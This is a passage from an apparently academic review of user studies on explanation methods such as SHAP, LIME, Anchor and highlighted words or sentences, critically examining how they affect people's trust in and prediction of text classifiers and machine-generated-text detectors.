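The heatmap group gave the lowest estimate of the classifier's accuracy, but the difference was significant only against the group shown articles and sources, so there is no firm evidence that the heatmap lowered perceived accuracy compared with no explanation. The heatmap group's drop in agreement was significant against every other group.

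Mohseni and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people avoid trusting the assistant too much once they saw that it relied on keywords. Participants did learn something about how it worked, since 63.5 percent of the heatmap group mentioned keywords when describing its reasoning, compared with 17.9 percent of those without explanations. But every group's average estimate of the assistant's accuracy was well below the true 75 percent. On this measure, people trusted the assistant too little even without explanations, and the heatmap group's estimate was the least accurate.

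The agreement rate is also hard to interpret. It is the number of stories on which a participant opened the prediction and agreed with it, divided by the number of stories the participant shared or reported as fake. Someone who never opened a prediction would therefore score zero without having rejected any advice. The heatmap group used the assistant significantly less than the group with both kinds of explanation, so part of the drop in agreement may come from participants not opening predictions. Mohseni and colleagues also do not report agreement separately for right and wrong predictions, although the fixed error rate would have made this easy.

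Participants also predicted the assistant's output for the last four stories. The heatmap group was right 54.65 percent of the time, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the group with both explanations was right 62.20 percent of the time. No group with explanations differed significantly from the group without them. Knowing that the assistant used keywords was evidently not enough for people to predict its decisions.

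### Highlights at three levels of accuracy

Since Mohseni and colleagues kept the assistant's accuracy constant, they could not test whether explanations help people recognise a better or worse model. Papenmeier and colleagues could, because their experiment with offensive tweets included not only the 97 percent classifier but also two that were right 76 and 3 percent of the time. Each appeared with no highlights, with faithful ones or with four random words highlighted. These are the average scores on the trust questionnaire:

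| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76 percent | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 percent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than highlights did, and highlights never raised trust. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier that was 76 percent accurate, but faithful ones did not, so people seem to have noticed that the random highlights made no sense when the classifier was also making visible mistakes. With the most accurate classifier, faithful and random highlights led to the same trust score.

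The gap in trust between the 97 and 76 percent classifiers was 0.4 without highlights and only 0.1 with faithful ones. If faithful highlights helped people judge a classifier, they should have widened this gap. This is only weak evidence that they don't help, because each condition had about 32 people and there was no statistical test of this comparison.

The participants' behaviour was no more encouraging. The 76 percent classifier gives a better measure of over-reliance than the 97 percent one because it made three or four mistakes in each set of 15 tweets. When participants had first answered correctly and this classifier was wrong, they switched to its answer 12 percent of the time with faithful highlights and 11 percent without. When their first answer was wrong and the classifier was right, they switched 27 percent of the time with faithful highlights and 33 percent without. Highlights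 had a much larger effect on over-reliance with the most accurate classifier.

The ratings of the 3 percent classifier reveal a weakness of the questionnaire. Papenmeier and colleagues made this classifier by training the accurate one on reversed labels, so it was just as predictable. A user who inverted its verdicts would have been right 97 percent of the time. Yet without highlights, people rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the accurate classifier. They probably judged how often the classifier agreed with them.

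### How to tell whether trust is better placed

Research on automation uses a stricter standard than a high trust rating. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by varying how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Ayoub and colleagues varied only the explanation, so their study could not show whether participants' trust would change with the system's trustworthiness.

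The simplest test of trust in a single classifier is to compare how often people accept its right and wrong predictions. Suppose that without SHAP, people accept 80 percent of the right predictions and 50 percent of the wrong ones. If these figures rise to 90 and 60 percent with SHAP, people trust the classifier more but are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the figures change to 90 and 40 percent instead, their trust is better placed.

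More trust can be useful even when it is indiscriminate. Suppose people go from accepting 80 percent of a classifier's correct predictions and 50 percent of its wrong ones to accepting 90 and 60 percent. If the classifier is right 97 percent of the time, the share of correct decisions would rise from 79.1 to 88.5 percent, because there are few errors to accept. This is the best argument for the result of Ayoub and colleagues, but it applies equally to anything else that makes people accept predictions, such as an advertisement. If the classifier is right half the time, the share of correct decisions would stay at 65 percent.

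*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study, reports separately how often people followed right and wrong recommendations. They followed wrong ones 62.0 percent of the time without explanations and 62.5 percent with feature-based explanations, the broad family that includes SHAP. Even without explanations, they followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones.

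Trust ratings may hardly measure trust itself. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written reasons as explanations of why a product review was fake. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written reasons, trust averaged 1.22. But the trust scores correlated at 0.97 with understandability and 0.95 with satisfaction, so participants were probably expressing one general preference. A language model wrote the reasons after being asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and Naveed and colleagues did not check whether these reasons were faithful to a classifier.

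A repeat of the COVID-19 experiment could use the same force plots with five right and five wrong predictions, and ask participants to accept or reject each one. The control group would see the predicted probability too, and another group would see plots with the SHAP values shuffled among the words. SHAP would have improved people's judgement if those who saw the real plots rejected more of the wrong predictions without also rejecting more of the right ones. Participants may struggle to tell this classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones, because even its correct verdict on one claim rested partly on words such as "help", "women" and "higher", which may seem no better as reasons than the words behind an error.

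## Highlighted words against highlighted sentences in reviews and Wikipedia articles

A single highlighted word, such as "help" in a claim about COVID-19, often makes little sense as a reason for a verdict. *More Than Words* tested whether people label texts more accurately and quickly when the software highlights whole sentences instead. The paper's statistical tests do not support its conclusion that sentences work significantly better than words.

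### Two ways to value a sentence

*More Than Words* distinguishes two ways to get a SHAP value for a sentence. The indirect method calculates the values of the sentence's tokens and adds them up. The direct method treats each sentence as one player, so the software masks it as a whole.

Adding up word values and masking whole sentences can give different sentence scores, even for a very short text. The model in the earlier example returns 1 if at least two of the words "superb", "moving" and "funny" are visible. If the review reads "Superb and moving. Funny too.", each of the three words has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding gives the first sentence 2/3 and the second 1/3. If the software masks whole sentences, the first sentence gets 1 and the second gets 0, because the first produces the full output of 1 with or without the second. The scores differ because the sum gives "funny" credit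 for coalitions in which it appears with only one of the other two words, and these never occur when sentences stay whole.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved that the two methods agree if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each group and the groups are statistically independent. A transformer does not meet the first condition, because it processes each token in relation to tokens in other sentences. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which take longer to calculate and are not generally the Shapley values of the groups. Owen values avoid the disagreement because they divide each group's Shapley value among its members (*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, 2015). With sentences as the groups, the Owen values of "superb" and "moving" therefore add up to the direct value of 1.

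Masking whole sentences also leaves the classifier with more natural texts. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, removed a random sentence from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the same number of random words from copies of those passages. Removing the words shifted BERT's internal representations of the texts by 8.6, compared with 4.1 for removing the sentences.

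Scoring sentences also takes far fewer model runs than scoring words. The passages averaged about 138 words in five sentences, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible coalitions of words but only about 34 of sentences. Rychener and colleagues tested how well the methods found the sentence that answers a question. Removing whole sentences scored 89 out of 100 with ten altered copies. LIME, with its word scores summed for each sentence, scored 38 with ten copies and 58 with a hundred. The test favours sentences, since the right answer was always a whole sentence, and it involved no human participants.

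### Three tests of stability

If two classifiers give the same answers but different explanations, users may not know which explanation to believe. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran two tests for this kind of problem in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. In the first, they trained the same model twice on the same data, with different random starting values, and compared the explanations. In the second, they compared a trained model's explanations with those of an "untrained" model, which should be different. The untrained model kept the weights of BERT or a similar language model, and only the layers on top, which turn the language model's output into a classification, had random weights.

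Both tests list the most important quarter of the tokens in each of two explanations and compare the lists. The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of four tokens that share three have an overlap of 3/5, or 60 percent. With SHAP values for BERT on film reviews, the average overlap was 68 percent between the two trained models and 15 percent between the trained and untrained ones. Random lists would overlap by about 14 percent, so SHAP did well on the second test. It did badly for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, where the overlap was 85 percent between the trained and untrained models and only 50 percent between the two trained ones.

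Low overlap between the SHAP explanations of two trained models is not necessarily caused by a flaw in SHAP. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that attributions may change because the model's reasoning has changed. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause of the differences. If a review contains several words of praise, two models can rely on different ones and still both classify it as positive.

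Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) found in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* that how much explanations vary between training runs depends on what the model has to learn. They trained 200 models per dataset and explained equally accurate ones with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. When every text in one class contained "John" and every text in the other contained "James", the explanations were almost identical across models. When a random word replaced "James", so that no particular word marked the second class, explanations for that class had a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average explanation.

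*More Than Words* applied the first two tests to sentences and added a third, in which SHAP explained the same prediction ten times. The researchers used Kernel SHAP's regression, which samples coalitions at random. The table shows the results for BERT as the median overlap for sentences minus the median overlap for words, in percentage points. A higher number is better for sentences in the first and third tests, and a lower number is better for them in the second.

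| Test and method | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained models, direct | +20 | +15 | −25 |
| Two trained models, indirect | +17 | +14 | +5 |
| Trained and untrained model, direct | −17 | −5 | −23 |
| Trained and untrained model, indirect | −8 | −5 | −9 |
| Ten repeated runs, direct | +62 | +65 | +12 |
| Ten repeated runs, indirect | −5 | −2 | −17 |

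Part of the advantage of sentences comes from there being fewer of them. The average film review has ten sentences and 232 words, so the top quarter contains two or three sentences but 58 words. The two trained models had exactly the same top sentences for 53 percent of the reviews and never had exactly the same top words, but two or three items are much easier to match than 58. The trained and untrained models had no top sentence in common for 49 percent of the reviews, compared with 8 percent for words. Two random selections from ten sentences would have none in common 62 percent of the time if each contained two sentences, and 29 percent of the time if each contained three.

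The large gains in the third test have a similar explanation. For a ten-sentence review, the researchers sampled about 2,070 coalitions, although ten sentences can form only 1,024, so repeated runs could not differ much. Adding up token values lacks this benefit because the software still samples from a vast number of word coalitions. SHAP's tree-based explainer, which does no random sampling, got a perfect score on a similar test with fixed classifiers in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024).

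### The experiment with crowdworkers

The researchers hired workers on Toloka, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned them to see plain text, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Each worker labelled 50 texts. Some judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and others judged whether excerpts from Wikipedia articles had a promotional or a neutral tone. The researchers left out the medical abstracts because judging them requires expertise.

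The highlights marked the 10 percent of each text with the highest attributions for BERT's prediction. The task screens did not show the prediction, and the colour did not indicate which class the words supported. When BERT split a word into pieces, the researchers averaged the pieces' values instead of adding them. They cut off any highlighted sentence that would have exceeded the 10 percent limit. An average sentence makes up a tenth of a ten-sentence review, so workers in the sentence condition often saw just one highlighted passage, which might stop before the end of the sentence.

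*More Than Words* never names the attribution method behind these highlights. But an appendix compares the workers' results with a computer test of the same explanations, and the figures it gives for that test are the ones for SHAP with whole sentences masked. The sentence highlights were therefore almost certainly based on SHAP values from the direct method.

| | Accuracy | Minutes for 50 texts | Information transfer rate |
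|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no highlights | 0.87 | 35.2 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews, words | 0.80 | 34.7 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.84 | 35.1 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia, no highlights | 0.62 | 38.2 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia, words | 0.61 | 52.2 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia, sentences | 0.65 | 34.1 | 0.0018 |

The information transfer rate combines accuracy and speed in one number. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed it as a measure of how well people understand a model's decisions, and *More Than Words* adapted it to true labels:

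ITR = I(y_h, y) / t

Here y_h stands for the worker's labels, y for the true labels and t for the average time per text in seconds. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the worker's label reveals about the true one. If two labels are equally common and a worker makes equally many mistakes on each, an accuracy of a gives

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

bits per text. A worker who is always right provides 1 bit, and one who guesses provides 0. An accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.28 bits.

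When accuracy is close to guessing, small gains in accuracy cause large relative gains in this measure. An accuracy of 0.61 gives about 0.035 bits and 0.65 gives about 0.066, so four percentage points nearly double the information. Combining this with the shorter working time, *More Than Words* reports an increase of more than 150 percent for sentences over words on Wikipedia. Workers shown sentences still mislabelled about a third of the articles, so the figure, though arithmetically correct, could easily make the improvement in their performance seem larger than it was.

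The paper gives the rates in bits per second, but they are probably in nats per second, because it used scikit-learn's *mutual_info_score*, which takes natural logarithms. Converting to bits would multiply every rate by about 1.44 and leave the ratios between conditions unchanged.

### Are the differences real?

The researchers used chi-square tests, which compare the number of right and wrong answers in each condition with the numbers expected if the conditions made no difference. The three conditions differed significantly overall for film reviews (χ² = 14.15, p = .001) but not for Wikipedia articles (χ² = 3.37, p = .19).

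When comparing words with sentences directly, the researchers lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .017 because making several comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. The p-values were .03 for film reviews and .10 for Wikipedia articles, so neither comparison met the threshold. The paper reports both results accurately but still calls the advantage of sentences over words significant.

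The overall difference for film reviews arises mainly because highlighted words lowered people's accuracy. A calculation from the published accuracies, comparing each format with no highlights, gives p = .0004 for words and about .10 for sentences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that highlighted words reduced accuracy than that highlighted sentences improved it.

Even this result is uncertain, because the statistical tests treat all the answers as independent. The 2,150 answers about film reviews came from 43 workers, and the 1,950 about Wikipedia articles came from 39. A careless worker is likely to be careless on many of the 50 texts, so three or four such people in one condition could produce a difference unrelated to the highlights.

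A common correction divides χ² by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are in being right or wrong. With 50 answers each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45. The χ² for film reviews falls from 14.15 to 4.1, and p rises from .001 to .13. The overall difference remains significant at .05 only if ρ is below about 0.03. *More Than Words* does not report ρ or compare the conditions by worker.

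The paper also says that word highlights significantly increased the time people spent on Wikipedia articles, but it reports no significance test. If the published spread is the standard deviation across workers, the 14-minute difference between word highlights and no highlights has a p-value of about .18, and the 18-minute difference between word and sentence highlights has a p-value of about .07. Neither reaches the usual .05 threshold. With only 12 to 15 workers per condition, one or two people who took a long break could account for much of either difference.

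The accuracy on Wikipedia is also hard to judge because 71 percent of articles in the full collection belong to the more common class. If the 50 excerpts had the same balance, a worker who always chose that class would have beaten the average of all three groups. The experiment also had no condition with randomly chosen sentences, so even a reliable advantage for sentences over words might only mean that a continuous passage distracts readers less than scattered words do.

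### Why did the highlights help in one task and not the other?

The researchers suggest that highlights are more useful when a task is difficult, since people did better with highlighted sentences than with plain text on Wikipedia articles but not on film reviews. Neither difference is reliable, so both may be due to chance. The suggestion is still plausible, because people who can already recognise a positive review have little to gain from a highlight.

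Whole passages may also matter more for judging whether an article is promotional than for judging whether a film review is positive. Naveed and colleagues argue that highlighting words suits tasks where each class has its own vocabulary, but is less useful for detecting fake reviews, which use much the same words as real ones.

In an earlier experiment, however, highlighted words did help people judge film reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann showed crowdworkers reviews with no highlights or with three words highlighted by either LIME or a simpler method, which picks words that tend to occur with a given prediction. Their accuracy rose from 78 percent without highlights to 82 percent with LIME and 85 percent with the simpler method. Their average time fell from 8.9 seconds to 7.2 with LIME and 6.7 with the simpler method.

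Several differences could explain why words helped in Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment but not in *More Than Words*. Three words are easier to take in than the 23 or so that make up a tenth of an average review. Schmidt and Biessmann's classifier was a logistic regression that gave each word a fixed weight, whereas in BERT a word's effect depends on its context. Their workers also spent about nine seconds on a review, compared with about 42 in the later experiment, and highlighted words are more useful to people who skim.

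Phrases are a possible compromise between words and sentences. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) highlighted pairs of phrases that differed in meaning between a text and its translation. Crowdworkers found subtle differences more reliably with these highlights than without any, at a lenient significance threshold of .1. The researchers did not test SHAP highlights on people, but they found that SHAP highlights matched passages marked by human annotators slightly less well than random highlights did.

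### True labels and the model's labels

Workers in *More Than Words* named the true label, so their accuracy does not directly show whether they understood BERT. In forward simulation, they would have named the label they expected BERT to predict. *More Than Words* treats the two tasks as almost equivalent because BERT is right on 92 percent of the film reviews and 94 percent of the Wikipedia articles. It also argues that labelling is closer to practice, where people use predictions and explanations to help find the right answer.

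The second argument is a good reason to study labelling, but the first does not make the results interchangeable. If BERT mislabels 8 percent of the reviews, a group's agreement with BERT can differ from its accuracy by up to eight percentage points. The word group was 80 percent accurate, so it could have agreed with BERT on 72 to 88 percent of the reviews. The sentence group was 84 percent accurate, so its range is 76 to 92 percent. The groups were only four points apart, so their order could have been reversed if participants had been asked to predict BERT's labels.

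The texts that BERT misclassifies would show whether highlights mislead people. At its usual accuracy, BERT would be wrong on about four of 50 film reviews and three of 50 articles. *More Than Words* says that comparing people's answers with the true labels can reveal when they blindly follow wrong predictions, but it does not report their accuracy on the misclassified texts separately.

Schmidt and Biessmann had already proposed a way to check for this. They divided the information transfer rate for the model's labels by the rate for the true labels. A ratio above 1 means people's answers followed the model's labels more closely than the true ones. For film reviews, the ratio was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with the simpler method. The simpler method, which made people most accurate, therefore also drew them towards the model's mistakes, even though they never saw its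 predictions.

The appendix to *More Than Words* also measures how well the explanations describe BERT. The researchers removed words or sentences in order of importance until BERT's prediction changed. For film reviews, this took removing 15 percent of the text with words and 61 percent with sentences. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 38 and 57 percent. The researchers were surprised that sentences did worse on this test, because people had labelled texts more accurately with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words.

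The two results are compatible because removing a sentence also removes many words that hardly affect BERT's classification. The words that matter may also be spread throughout a review, so that nearly every sentence has to be removed before the classification changes. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, since a text with scattered words missing is less natural than one with whole sentences missing, and BERT may change its classification for that reason alone. A developer who wants to know which expressions affect BERT's classification would still learn more from highlighted words, even if a reader labelling reviews would do better without them.

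## Predicting a detector of machine-written text

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth asked 36 people to predict whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or by a language model. The workers in *More Than Words* had instead named the true labels. Among participants who saw SHAP explanations, accuracy at predicting the detectors' labels rose from 75.5 to 77.8 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

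A detector's output is harder to predict than a film-review classifier's because most readers don't know what to look for. Most people can guess that "wonderful" suggests a positive review, but few could list the habits that mark a text as ChatGPT's. Readers therefore have more to learn from an explanation of a detector.

### Three detectors and 305 documents

The documents dealt with finance, medicine and computer science. People had written half of them and ChatGPT the other half. Schoenegger and colleagues took them from a public collection, kept only texts of 50 to 150 words, and left out two of its sources because stray formatting gave the human texts away. Of the remaining 1,016 documents they used 305, since explanations took a long time to compute. They tested three detectors, two of which they named after the lead researchers who built them:

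| Detector | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | RoBERTa, trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers | 99% |
| Solaiman | RoBERTa, trained on texts by GPT-2, a much older model | 92% |
| DetectGPT | Compares the text with slightly rewritten copies | 74% |

DetectGPT needs no training examples. One language model rewrites small parts of the text, and a second calculates how probable the original and the rewrites are. The detector then computes

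d = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the original text and x′ stands for the rewrites. A language model mostly picks words it considers likely, so changing them tends to make its text less probable, and d is large. Human text loses less. If d exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the text as machine-written.

Explaining a single prediction requires running the detector hundreds of times. To make this feasible, Schoenegger and colleagues ran DetectGPT with a very small language model and five rewrites per text instead of 100. Because the rewrites are random, the same text can get a different score on a second run.

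### Anchor's if-then rules

Schoenegger and colleagues compared SHAP's usual explainer for text with LIME and with Anchor, which produces rules instead of attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed Anchor (*Anchors*, 2018) because users of LIME cannot tell when an explanation of one text applies to another. For example, someone who sees "not" marked as positive in "This movie is not bad" may expect it to be positive in other reviews.

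An anchor is a set of words that practically guarantees the prediction. For a text x that receives the label f(x), a set of words A from that text is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A) ≥ τ

Here z is an altered copy of the text that keeps the words in A and may replace the others with similar words. The threshold τ is the minimum precision for a rule, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. For the review above, the rule is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, testing candidates on altered copies. Among the rules that are precise enough, it picks the one that applies to the most copies.

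Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students, who predicted the outputs of two classifiers of personal records and a program that answers questions about photographs. After seeing one anchor, students were right in 93 to 100 percent of the predictions they made, compared with 58 to 98 percent after one LIME explanation. But they could also answer "I don't know", and they made a prediction in only 25 to 43 percent of cases with anchors, compared with 54 to 89 percent with LIME. The students seem to have learned from the anchors when to abstain. Schoenegger and colleagues made participants choose "machine" or "human" every time, so this advantage could not appear in their results.

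The anchors in the detector experiment were also weaker. With the default settings, the search often ran for more than an hour on one document, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered τ to 0.75, limited the search and changed at most a fifth of the words in each copy. If a detector gives most of these lightly edited copies the original label, almost any word can qualify as an anchor.

### Tests without people

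Before testing the explanations on people, Schoenegger and colleagues checked them automatically. The table shows averages over the three detectors for all but one of these tests. Higher values are better, and the last column gives the result for random importance scores.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Consistency | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
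| Continuity | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| Contrastivity, new ending against old ending | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| Contrastivity, new ending against opening | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

The pointing game uses documents assembled from random sentences, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. If the detector labels such a mixture "machine", the word with the highest attribution should come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. The score is the share of these mixtures in which it does. SHAP did best with the Guo detector, scoring 0.812, compared with 0.635 for random attributions.

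The game assumes that a detector's label depends on the sentences that belong to the class it names. This is doubtful for the Solaiman detector. Random scores reached only 0.484, so its label for a mixture evidently depended little on which class supplied most of the words, although SHAP still scored 0.631. For DetectGPT, SHAP (0.635) and LIME (0.631) scored almost the same.

Consistency measures how well five explanations of the same prediction agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. SHAP scored 1 for the Guo and Solaiman detectors, but only 0.084 for DetectGPT because that detector's own output fluctuates. Participants therefore saw SHAP values for DetectGPT that a second calculation would hardly have reproduced. LIME scored low partly because Schoenegger and colleagues limited it to 1,000 altered copies per explanation, instead of the usual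 5,000, to match SHAP's running time.

To test continuity, the researchers had a language model replace one word of a document and kept five altered versions that received the same label as the original. The explanations of the unchanged parts should stay much the same. SHAP scored above 0.8 for the two fixed detectors and 0.081 for DetectGPT.

Contrastivity tests the opposite case, in which the label changes. The researchers replaced the end of a document with a new ending written by a language model, cutting further back until the detector changed its label. A good explanation should give the new ending more weight towards the new label than it gave the old ending, and more than it gives the unchanged opening. SHAP passed the first check in 80 percent of cases and the second in 77 percent. Local accuracy probably makes the first check easier for SHAP, because its values must add up to the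 new score and only the ending has changed.

### Removing the important words

The remaining test is the usual check of faithfulness. It masks the ten tokens (words or word pieces) that an explanation ranks highest, counts how many of the detector's predictions change, and compares that count with the one from masking ten random tokens.

| Tokens masked | Correct predictions overturned | Wrong predictions corrected |
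|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top ten | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LIME's top ten | 46.9% | 57.3% |
| Anchor's | 28.3% | 100.0% |
| Ten at random | 51.2% | 75.1% |

The words SHAP selected were no better than words selected at random, so the paper's summary that SHAP performed best across all automated metrics is too favourable. The second column is less informative because 78 of the 105 wrong predictions came from DetectGPT.

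SHAP may not have found the important words, or the masks themselves may have changed the labels. Ten random tokens are a small part of most of these documents, yet masking them overturned half of the correct predictions. A detector that gave every damaged text the same label would produce roughly this result, since half of the documents belong to each class. A film review with ten words missing is usually still recognisable as praise or criticism, but a detector may treat the gaps as evidence of who wrote the text. Schoenegger and colleagues noticed that replacing words at random made the detectors more likely to classify texts as human, probably because it made the texts less coherent.

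This also affects the SHAP values, which the library calculates from masked copies. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, includes a SHAP plot for a text by ChatGPT. The Guo detector gives the text a 0.9992 probability of being machine-written, while the base value, the probability for a fully masked copy, is 0.0005. The SHAP values account for this difference, so they explain what distinguishes the text from a row of masks but not directly what distinguishes it from human writing.

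If the base value is similar for other documents, explanations of human texts are even less informative. A text that the detector confidently labels human would score almost the same as its masked copy, so its SHAP values would add up to nearly zero.

DetectGPT has a further problem with masks because it must rewrite each masked copy before scoring it. Schoenegger notes that the rewriting model often fails on short or incoherent text, and the software then inserts random words. The researchers also tried hiding tokens by replacing them with padding tokens or spaces, or by deleting them, but found no method that suited all three detectors.

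### Four phases and paired documents

The experiment with people follows the design of Hase and Bansal and has four phases:

1. Participants study 18 documents with the detector's labels and try to work out the reasons for them.
2. They predict the detector's labels for 18 other documents.
3. They see the first 18 documents again, now with explanations, and rate each explanation.
4. They predict the labels for the same documents as in the second phase.

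The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one explanation method and one detector, with four people assigned to each of the nine combinations. The documents they had to label had no explanations, so they could not infer the answer from the colours. To improve, they had to learn something from the explained documents that also applied to the unexplained ones.

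Predicting the detector's label would be almost impossible with unrelated documents, so Schoenegger and colleagues paired each document to study with a similar one to label. For SHAP and LIME, they looked for pairs whose explanations highlighted similar words, and for Anchor, pairs that shared a rule and a label. One pair consists of two ChatGPT texts, about automated decision-making and predictive analytics.

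However, the pairs were only slightly more alike than random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap in vocabulary was 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.11 or 0.12 for random pairs. Each explanation method supplied six of the 18 pairs, and everyone assigned to the same detector saw all 18, so for a participant given SHAP explanations, 12 of the pairs came from the other two methods. This made the comparison between methods fair but gave each method less chance to help.

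### Did the explanations help?

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | .551 |
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | .006 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

The paper reports these changes relative to the starting accuracy, as +3.07 percent for SHAP, −13.12 percent for LIME and +0.67 percent for Anchor. In percentage points, the changes are +2.3, −9.7 and +0.5.

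Twelve people each made predictions for 18 documents, for a total of 216 predictions per method. With SHAP, correct predictions rose from 163 to 168. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed and checks whether they changed equally often in both directions. The published figures imply that with SHAP about 25 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. With LIME, about 16 changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

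The experiment could have missed an improvement from SHAP large enough to matter in practice, so its result does not show that the explanations are useless. If all answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 8. SHAP would have needed a gain of about 7 points to reach significance at .05. An experiment of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of about 9 points. If each person's answers are modestly correlated, at 0.05, the effect would need to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection.

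The same correlation weakens the evidence against LIME. With the correction used in the previous section for *More Than Words*, p rises from .006 to about .04 if the correlation is 0.05 and to .09 if it is 0.1. LIME's drop is still more convincing than SHAP's gain because it occurred with all three detectors and ranged from 7 to 11 points. SHAP gained 7 points with the Guo detector, gained 1 with Solaiman and lost 1 with DetectGPT. It helped most with the detector for which its explanations had done best in the pointing game, but with four people per detector this could easily be a coincidence.

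No group repeated the task without explanations. Participants saw every document twice, so practice alone could have produced SHAP's small gain. Tiredness is less likely to explain LIME's loss, because the other two groups worked through the same phases and did not get worse. The difference between SHAP's gain and LIME's loss is 12 points, with a p-value of about .008 if all answers are independent and about .05 with the modest correlation. The claim that SHAP explanations are better than these LIME explanations therefore has more support than the claim that they are better than no explanations.

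Participants could also do well without understanding the detector. The Guo detector is right 99 percent of the time, so anyone who recognises ChatGPT's style can predict the detector's labels. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users are accurate at detecting machine-written text. The screens in the first and third phases also showed whether the detector had been right, which gave participants practice in telling the two kinds of text apart. Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the detector's labels, which stops people from succeeding by counting, but unlike Hase and Bansal, they did not balance right and wrong predictions.

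Individual words may also not show clearly what a detector reacts to. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), SHAP values for two detectors show that general phrases such as "A recent study suggests" pushed texts towards "AI", while specific names pushed them towards "human". Invented names, including those of a courthouse and a judge in a made-up news story, had the same effect as real ones. A participant who sees "Mesa County Courthouse" highlighted has to realise that specificity matters in general, because the next document will not mention that courthouse. Someone who compares hundreds of explanations is more likely to notice this pattern than someone who studies 18.

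### LIME's higher ratings

In the third phase, participants rated each explanation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | I understand why the detector decided this way | I better understand how it works | This will help me predict its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

On average, people who saw LIME agreed that it would help them predict the detector, but then predicted it less accurately than before. LIME received its highest ratings (3.65 to 4.00) for the Solaiman detector, where accuracy also fell the most, from 68 to 57 percent.

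The ranking of the methods is less certain, because different people rated each one and the paper reports no significance test for the ratings. For the Guo detector, SHAP scored slightly higher than LIME on the first statement. LIME's ratings can mislead even if it wasn't rated best, because its users were mildly positive about it and nothing in their later answers justified that.

The display may have affected both results. LIME showed only the ten most influential words and a bar chart, while SHAP gave every word a value and added a force plot. Schoenegger suggests that people may have preferred LIME because it was shorter or they were more familiar with bar charts. A short list can also seem clearer than it should if its words change with every calculation, as LIME's did here. The methods differed in both their values and their displays, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of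 the two. Showing SHAP's ten largest values in LIME's format would have done so.

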